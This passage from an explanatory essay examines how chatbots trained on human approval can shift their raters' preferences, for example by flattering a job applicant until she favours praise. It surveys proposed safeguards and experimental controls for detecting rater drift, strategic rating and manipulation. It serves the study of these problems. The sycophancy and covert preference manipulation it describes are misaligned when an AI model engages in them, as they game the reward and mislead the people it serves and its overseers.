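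Carroll and colleagues propose a cautious rule, *ParetoUD*. It allows a policy only if the policy is at least as good as the system doing nothing, by every taste the person could have. Among the allowed policies, it picks one for which no other allowed policy is better by one taste and at least as good by all the others. Suppose that if the system did nothing, the applicant would ask a friend, whose comments over ten days are worth 6 points by the applicant's original taste and 4 by her changed taste. The rule allows A, which scores 10 and 5, but forbids B, which scores only 4.5 by her original taste.

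The result depends heavily on how much the alternative is worth. If the friend's comments were worth 7 points by her changed taste, the rule would forbid A as well, and the chatbot would have to do nothing. If they were worth nothing by either taste, the rule would allow both A and B. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing will often be the only allowed policy. Their analysis assumes complete knowledge of how people's tastes change, so better data alone would not remove the conflict.

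### Teaching, persuasion and the choice of a moment

The main objection to these remedies is that a ban on influencing people's preferences also bans teaching and honest persuasion. If B is the lesson about employers, forbidding it leaves the applicant with the easier comments she already liked. Judging by her original taste has a related fault, because whatever she happened to like when she started remains the standard.

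Carroll and colleagues imagine a user, Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to order some. Her earlier preference may be the more considered one, so a rule that always favours the earlier or the later preference will sometimes be wrong.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reply that a system can influence people without having an incentive to do so. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is easy to manipulate and it is hard to say what state of it would be good. Their method gives the system no credit for effects that run through a delicate part. For the applicant, the method would replace her actual taste with an estimate of what her taste would have been under some default, so B would again score 4.5. The remedies that use a default policy or the current reward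 function are special cases of this method.

The system can still respond to changes it did not seek. In one example, a program has to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the shorter path. It does not push the person into the river, but if the person has already fallen in, it takes the shorter path.

This reply answers only part of the objection. The chatbot may teach the applicant as a side effect of helping her, but training does not reward it for the better judgement she gains, so it has no incentive to give a lesson that she would value only afterwards. The method also assumes that unintended influence is harmless. In a simulated recommender where users grew more interested in whatever they saw, Farquhar and colleagues found that the method slowed the drift in preferences but did not stop it, and that even random recommendations caused some drift.

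Another reply is to judge how a system influences people. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note that people generally know when someone is trying to persuade them, but manipulation is often covert. The applicant would know that she was getting a lesson but might not notice sustained flattery. But covertness is hard to measure, because users can be wrong about what a system is doing, and asking them whether it is manipulating them may prompt them to say yes.

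Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, consider it implausible to prevent all influence and criticise ParetoUD for tending towards inaction. They would instead limit how far a system can move someone's preferences from a baseline:

distance between her taste with the chatbot and her taste with the baseline ≤ limit

The limit applies to each step and to the total over time. In education, the baseline could be a human tutor. Suppose the chatbot moves the applicant's taste by 1 unit and a tutor would have moved it by 0.8 units in the same direction. The chatbot has then moved her taste by 0.2 units compared with the tutor, but by 1 unit compared with no help.

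Kanwal and Tran also require that the system not increase factual errors that shape a person's preferences, and that she endorse the result afterwards. The condition on errors helps separate the two stories about B, because telling the applicant that she is too talented for criticism probably gives her a false belief. The endorsement condition is weaker because it relies on her final taste, and someone who has come to love flattery may well endorse it.

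All of these replies still require developers to decide which comparison is fair, because comparisons with a tutor, a switched-off system and a default policy can lead to different conclusions about B. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that deciding which changes are improvements is a normative choice. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question to whole populations, whose values also change through cultural drift and from one generation to the next.

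### What a developer could estimate

Approval totals are the easiest quantities to estimate. A company could randomly assign users to A or B and add up each group's ratings. If it looked only at these totals, it would choose B.

A company could also measure how often people change their answers without a chatbot's influence, and compare its users with that baseline. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people in three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Six of the 60 pairs in each session were repeats. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. The changes might come from reflection or from tiredness, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that it is hard to tell which from the choices alone.

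Estimating a shift in taste takes more assumptions. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on records of past interactions to predict how preferences would change under a new recommender. One of their baselines was how preferences would develop if the recommendations were random. They measured the shift by how much more people valued what they chose than they would have valued it with the baseline preferences. For B, with the original taste as the baseline, the difference is 9 × (2 − 0.5) = 13.5 points, and for A it is zero. If a developer multiplied this difference by a weight and subtracted the result from the approval total, A would overtake B once the weight exceeded 0.59. The method worked well in simulations, but it assumes how preferences lead to choices, and the team did not test it on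 real users.

The 4.5 is the hardest figure to estimate because the applicant's taste has changed after the first day. The developer could show her examples of the later outputs at the start, but seeing them might also change her taste. Asking similar people who have never used B would avoid this but give only a group average. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot isolate the effects that bypass a person's taste. Developers would need further assumptions, such as those built into a simulation.

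## Tests that separate evaluation from strategic and induced responses

A company that sees approval of its chatbot rise needs to know whether the answers got better or the raters changed. Approval totals cannot distinguish between these explanations, but experiments can separate some of the causes. Neurofeedback researchers face a similar problem when participants improve during training.

### Controls from neurofeedback research

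*Consensus on the reporting and experimental design* (Ros, Enriquez-Geppert and colleagues, 2020) presents the CRED-nf checklist of good practices for neurofeedback experiments and distinguishes five reasons why a participant might improve. She may have learned to control the target signal, responded to the setting (such as the trainer's attention), benefited from expecting to improve, got better at the test by repeating it, or changed naturally over time. These effects can add up and can also strengthen or weaken each other.

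Gevensleben, Albrecht and colleagues (2014), in *Neurofeedback of slow cortical potentials*, had already combined many of the recommended controls in one small experiment. Nine adults practised controlling slow voltage shifts at the scalp. Another eleven saw recordings of other people's feedback, scaled so that they seemed to be learning poorly, moderately or well. Neither the participants nor the trainers knew who was in which group. After each session, participants guessed whether their training was real, but they could not tell with confidence. At least a third of the trials had no feedback, and the software corrected for eye movements. Both groups improved by similar amounts on an attention test, so the improvement probably came from practice rather than the trained signal.

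Developers could adapt these controls to raters roughly as follows.

| Control in neurofeedback | What it helps to rule out | Counterpart for raters |
|---|---|---|
| Sham feedback | Practice, expectation and the passage of time | Fresh raters, or raters who have used a neutral chatbot for as long |
| Blinding | Effects of knowing one's group | Hiding which version wrote an answer |
| Reversed reward | Effects that push everyone the same way | A flattering chatbot for some raters and a critical one for others |
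| Trials without feedback | Performance that depends on the display | Ratings that do not affect training, and fixed reference items |
| Measuring artefacts | Signals that move through breathing or blinking | Items with known answers, and records of answer length and time spent |
| Long-term follow-up | Effects that fade | Delayed ratings |

Fresh raters are a weaker control than sham feedback because they differ from exposed raters in practice and expectations as well as in contact with the system. Neurofeedback trials suggest that these extra differences can matter. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of neurofeedback training efficacy and neural mechanisms* covers nine trials for post-traumatic stress disorder. The three with the largest effects had passive control groups and followed the checklist least.

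Belief alone can also affect how people respond. In *Neural substrates of cognitive control under the belief of getting neurofeedback training*, Ninaus, Kober and colleagues (2013) asked 20 people to control moving bars with their brain activity, but the bars were a recording. Nobody noticed, and participants rated their control at 2.69 out of 5 on average. Trying to control the bars was enough to activate brain regions involved in deliberate control. A rater who believes that a chatbot is learning from her may likewise see improvements that are not there. To measure this, researchers could tell all raters that their chatbot may or may not adapt to them, and have only half of the chatbots adapt.

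Reversing the reward was the most persuasive control in the experiment on liking faces, but researchers need to compare the two directions with each other and not just with a baseline. In *Amygdala Regulation Following fMRI-Neurofeedback without Instructed Strategies*, people who had finished training had higher amygdala activity when they tried to raise it than when they tried to lower it. Activity was below the resting level in both cases, so a comparison with rest alone would have suggested that trying to raise it had failed. Similarly, weeks of rating might make people harsher overall, even if a flattering chatbot made them more lenient than a critical one did.

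### Splitting a 22-point rise

Suppose the company behind the job applicant's chatbot has kept a sample of the old version's outputs. It recruits fresh raters, who have never used the system, and exposed raters, who have used it for several weeks. Both groups rate old and new outputs, with these approval rates.

| | Old outputs | New outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh raters | 50% | 60% |
| Exposed raters | 58% | 72% |

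If the company had only the ratings from launch, when everyone was fresh, and the latest ones from exposed users, it would see a rise from 50% to 72%. With all four figures it can split the 22 points:

outputs: 60 − 50 = 10
raters: 58 − 50 = 8
interaction: (72 − 58) − (60 − 50) = 4

Fresh raters approve the new outputs 10 points more often than the old ones, a difference that exposure cannot explain. Exposed raters approve the old outputs 8 points more often than fresh raters do, and since both groups are judging the same outputs, better outputs cannot be the reason. Together these differences would bring approval to 68%. The remaining 4 points are an *interaction*, meaning that exposure raises approval of the new outputs more than it raises approval of the old ones. A chatbot could produce this pattern by making people fond of praise and then supplying more of it, or by teaching them to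 recognise good advice and then giving more of it.

Crediting the 4 points to either the outputs or the raters would be arbitrary. The new version is 10 points better by the standards of fresh raters and 14 points better by those of exposed raters. The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. If better outputs and exposure each multiplied the odds of approval, the expected figure without an interaction would be 67% instead of 68%.

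With 1,000 independent ratings in each of the four cells, the margin of error would be about 4 points for the 8-point difference and about 6 points for the interaction. The company could be fairly sure that exposure mattered, but not that there was an interaction.

Ratings from people who work under the same conditions are not independent. In an illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has directly measured this correlation for RLHF raters. The company could reduce the problem by dividing each team between the fresh and exposed groups, so that shared conditions affect both groups.

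### Letting chance decide who is exposed

The split is valid only if users are assigned to the system at random. Otherwise, the 8-point difference might exist only because users who disliked flattery left.

The company should recruit everyone first and randomly assign people to use the chatbot or not. It should then ask each person to rate a random selection of unlabelled old and new outputs responding to the same kinds of request. People who stop using the chatbot should still give final ratings, because leaving them out would bring back the selection effect.

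Several experiments have used random assignment of this kind. In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, while a control group used none. The researchers studied how people's attitudes to their own relationships changed. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment that varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users and tracked their preferences over 20 daily sessions. A trend in such ratings may come from changes in the person or from differences between the daily conversations. If everyone also rated the same set of outputs at the end, researchers could isolate the change in the person.

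The test can also include a period without the AI. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, researchers randomly assigned 199 people to do a classification task either with help from a biased AI or alone. They then removed the AI to see whether its influence persisted, including on material people had not seen before.

Fresh raters, who are new to the system under test, may have spent a year with a similar chatbot from another company. If their standards have already shifted as a result, comparing them with exposed raters would understate the effect of exposure. The comparison also can't show whether exposed raters sincerely changed their standards or learned which ratings would get them the answers they wanted.

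### Rating the same outputs every month

The company could check for change more cheaply by mixing the same 100 reference outputs into its raters' work every month. These outputs stay the same, so any change in their approval rate must come from the raters or the conditions in which they work. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to remedy labels that drift over time.

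Raters may remember the reference outputs and repeat their earlier answers, which would hide a change. Conversely, standards can change for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. An answer that was impressive in January may look ordinary in June because rival products have improved. A control group helps if the company compares the two groups directly, which Ros and colleagues consider essential. Suppose approval of the reference outputs rises from 50% to 58% among exposed raters, which is statistically significant, and from 50% to 55% among controls, which is not. Exposure then accounts for only 3 of the 8 points, and that difference may be due to chance.

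Measuring agreement between raters can't replace these tests, because raters whose ratings have all shifted by the same amount may agree as well as before.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for drift in existing preference data, within a rater's session and over calendar time, after accounting for changes in topic, model and instructions. Such datasets often record when a rater made a choice but usually not what she had seen before, so outside researchers might find drift without being able to link it to exposure. A company with complete records could check whether drift and exposure are correlated, but it would still need random assignment to show that exposure caused the drift.

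Even small drifts in raters' preferences are worth finding, because training can amplify them. In another illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, a fifth of the ratings come from raters whose preferences have shifted by 15 percentage points. This moves the overall preference between two equally good answers from 50% to 53%, and the gap between their fitted scores from zero to 0.12. Training at a strength of 10 would then multiply the odds of the favoured answer by e^1.2, or about 3.3.

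### Ratings that do not affect training

A rater can be strategic from her first day, so using new raters or reference outputs is not a reliable way to detect strategy. A better test compares ratings that people know will affect a system (*consequential* ratings) with ratings they know will not (*inconsequential* ratings).

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, gave 657 people a music player and told a random half that it would learn their taste and recommend music to them at the end. They told the others that it would learn what people in general like. The player actually chose songs at random for everyone, so the music could not explain any difference between the groups. People who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes on average and skipped more songs within the first five seconds.

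Before a second listening session, Cen and colleagues also told some people that the program would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. People in the first group gave an average of 11.7 likes and dislikes, compared with 6.4 in the second. People in the second group also gave fewer than those told nothing about the method, although their instructions did not mention likes. They apparently acted on their own theory of how the program worked, which makes it less likely that they were just trying to please the experimenters.

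These results show that people adjust how much feedback they give, but someone who rates more songs may still be rating each one honestly. The survey afterwards provides better evidence of misleading feedback. Nearly half of the participants said they try to steer real platforms, and some said they ignore things they like so that the platform won't show them too many similar ones.

For a chatbot, all raters should judge the same outputs, so that the company can compare their ratings as well as their response rates. Suppose exposed raters approve 72% of the new outputs when their ratings will train the chatbot and 66% when they will not. The 6-point difference might come from strategy or from effort, since people may read less carefully when nothing depends on their answer. The company can check whether effort differed by including some items with known answers in both conditions.

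Some raters may still be strategic even if the averages are equal. If half push approval up by 10 points and half push it down by 10, the average does not change. The company should therefore also check whether ratings are more spread out when they count. It also has to leave the inconsequential ratings out of training, as promised. Even then, paid raters may choose answers to please the client, because the comparison removes only the motive to influence the model.

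The company should use different people for the two conditions. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, studied people playing the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. People who believed their choices would train an AI to make proposals changed their behaviour to teach it to be fair, whether or not they could benefit from the training. They kept behaving this way when they played again, knowing that their choices would no longer train an AI.

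A company that first collected ratings that had consequences, and then asked the same people for ratings that had none, might find no difference and wrongly rule out strategy. The raters' strategic response would probably have become an induced one, because they continued a behaviour after it stopped having the effect they had adopted it for.

Participants' motives are less certain than the change in their behaviour. The researchers did not ask about motives, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news article from Washington University in St. Louis. Kool suggests that the task may simply have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The payouts were only $1 to $6, according to the article, so participants gave up little money to teach the AI to be fair. Professional raters might behave differently if honesty or strategy affected their income.

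### Ratings after the outcome is known

When the applicant rates advice about her letter, she does not yet know whether it will work. If she rates it later, she can take the result into account. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 200 people and two chatbots that gave shopping advice. The team had trained one chatbot on immediate feedback and the other on feedback that took the outcome of a purchase into account. A language model, rather than people, had supplied both kinds of feedback.

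Each participant received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asked a chatbot about three products, and decided whether to buy one. Participants then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Liang and colleagues also scored each decision, giving 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. A suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $400 when a suitable product was available for $300 scored 0.75.

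| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating | Rating after the outcome | Decision score | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The chatbots received almost the same immediate ratings, although one led to much worse decisions. The later ratings reflected this difference. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the immediate ratings had no significant relation to the decision scores.

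The delay itself probably mattered little, since participants gave the second rating in the same session, after the experimenters had revealed what the product was like. A company that asked the applicant for another rating a month later, without any news from employers, would not get the same benefit. Delayed ratings are therefore best at revealing exploited errors that a clear outcome can correct. Many outcomes are less clear than a television's resolution; for example, an employer who rejects a letter rarely explains why.

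Delayed ratings are also less useful against an induced taste. The experimenters had fixed participants' requirements, so the chatbots could not change what counted as a good purchase. But an applicant who has come to like praise may like it even more a month later if she keeps using the chatbot.

### Items with known answers

The company already knows the right verdict on some outputs, because a program passes or fails its tests or an editor has planted a mistake in a letter. Raters' accuracy on these items can show whether their judgement has improved. Wen and colleagues measured raters' errors this way.

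The items must include both good and bad outputs. Suppose half of the old outputs are correct, and that fresh raters approve 50% of the full set while exposed raters approve 58%, as in the earlier example. This 8-point rise could have arisen in very different ways.

| Raters | Correct outputs approved | Wrong outputs approved | Overall approval | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 70% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
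| Exposed, judging better | 82% | 34% | 58% | 74% |
| Exposed, only more lenient | 78% | 38% | 58% | 70% |
| Exposed, judging worse | 70% | 46% | 58% | 62% |

All three kinds of exposed rater would approve the same number of outputs. Checking their approvals against the known answers distinguishes them, though even the raters whose judgement improved approve slightly more wrong outputs than fresh raters do. If wrong answers are dangerous, as in medical advice, the company may prefer the fresh raters despite their lower accuracy.

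Raters who recognise test items may take more care with them than with ordinary work, so the company has to make the two look alike. It also can't assume that accuracy on one kind of question carries over to another. For example, a rater who has lost her tolerance for blunt criticism may still catch every factual error in a letter.

### Paying raters by what their peers report

*Peer prediction* is a way of paying raters to be honest when nobody knows the right answer. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains the original method, which Miller and colleagues proposed in 2005. A rater earns more the better her report predicts the report of a randomly chosen peer.

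Suppose half of all answers are good, and each rater independently forms the right opinion of an answer 80% of the time. If she thinks that an answer is good, the probability that a peer agrees is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

As long as a rater's peers are honest, her honest report matches a peer's report 68% of the time and a false one matches 32% of the time, whether she thinks an answer is good or bad. A bonus for matching therefore rewards honesty, even though nobody checks the answer.

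If raters are paid for matching each other's reports, raters who all agree to approve everything match 100% of the time and earn more than honest raters. One remedy is to subtract the rate at which two raters' reports match on different answers from the rate at which they match on the same answer. If honest raters match 68% of the time on the same answer and 50% on different answers, they earn 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18, while raters who approve everything earn 1 − 1 = 0.

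Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, note that the usual guarantees concern a rater's average score. A rater who gets a bonus only above some threshold might do better by gambling on a dishonest strategy. For yes-or-no judgements, they designed a method in which honesty gives a rater at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy.

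*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extends peer prediction to rankings and mentions RLHF as a possible use. The score for two rankings is the number of pairs they put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If one rater ranks three answers A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B, the raters agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so the score is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

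None of this helps if exposure has given all the raters the same bias. Suppose half of the answers contain praise, and praise is unrelated to quality. After months with the chatbot, every rater approves 80% of the answers with praise and 20% of the others. Their reports match 68% of the time on the same answer and 50% on different ones, so they earn 0.18, the same as when they judged quality. A rater who still judges by quality matches her peers only half the time and earns nothing. She could earn 0.3 by approving every answer that contains praise and no others, so the payment gives her a reason to report the shared bias instead of her own opinion.

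The company could compare exposed raters with unexposed ones instead, but then it would also penalise anyone whose judgement had improved. The payment also doesn't stop a rater from rating strategically if they care more about influencing the chatbot than about the bonus.

Chen and colleagues tested their method on simulated rankings and a dataset of people's sushi preferences, not on people rating AI outputs. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate language models instead of paying human raters. A model's answer scores well if it helps another, possibly weaker, model predict a third model's answer.

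### Whether a changed rater judges better

Exposed raters approved 58% of the old outputs, compared with 50% for fresh raters. The exposed raters may have learned to notice useful advice that fresh raters overlook, or they may have stopped minding vague compliments.

Ratings alone cannot show which of these explanations is correct. Any set of figures fits equally well with the exposed raters having become too lenient or the fresh raters being too strict. A reversed-direction experiment has the same limit. If a flattering chatbot raised approval and a critical one lowered it, the result would show that exposure matters, but not which change improved the raters' judgement. Asking raters to explain themselves would not settle the question either, since people can defend choices they never made.

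To decide which raters judge better, the company needs a measure of quality that does not depend on the disputed ratings. For job application letters, it could collect pairs of versions about which fresh and exposed raters disagree. Consenting applicants would then send employers one version or the other, chosen at random. If the versions that exposed raters preferred led to interviews 12% of the time and the others 9%, the exposed raters would have judged better by this measure. A difference of that size would be just statistically significant with about 800 letters of each kind.

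An interview is only one standard, and it can be a poor one. Employers may reward exaggeration, and their decisions don't show whether the chatbot was tactful with the applicant. The company could ask an experienced careers adviser who has never used the chatbot to judge its tact. The chatbot would not have influenced her judgement, but she might still be wrong, and another adviser might disagree. If no outcome or known answer can settle the disagreement, the developers have to choose whose judgement to train on.
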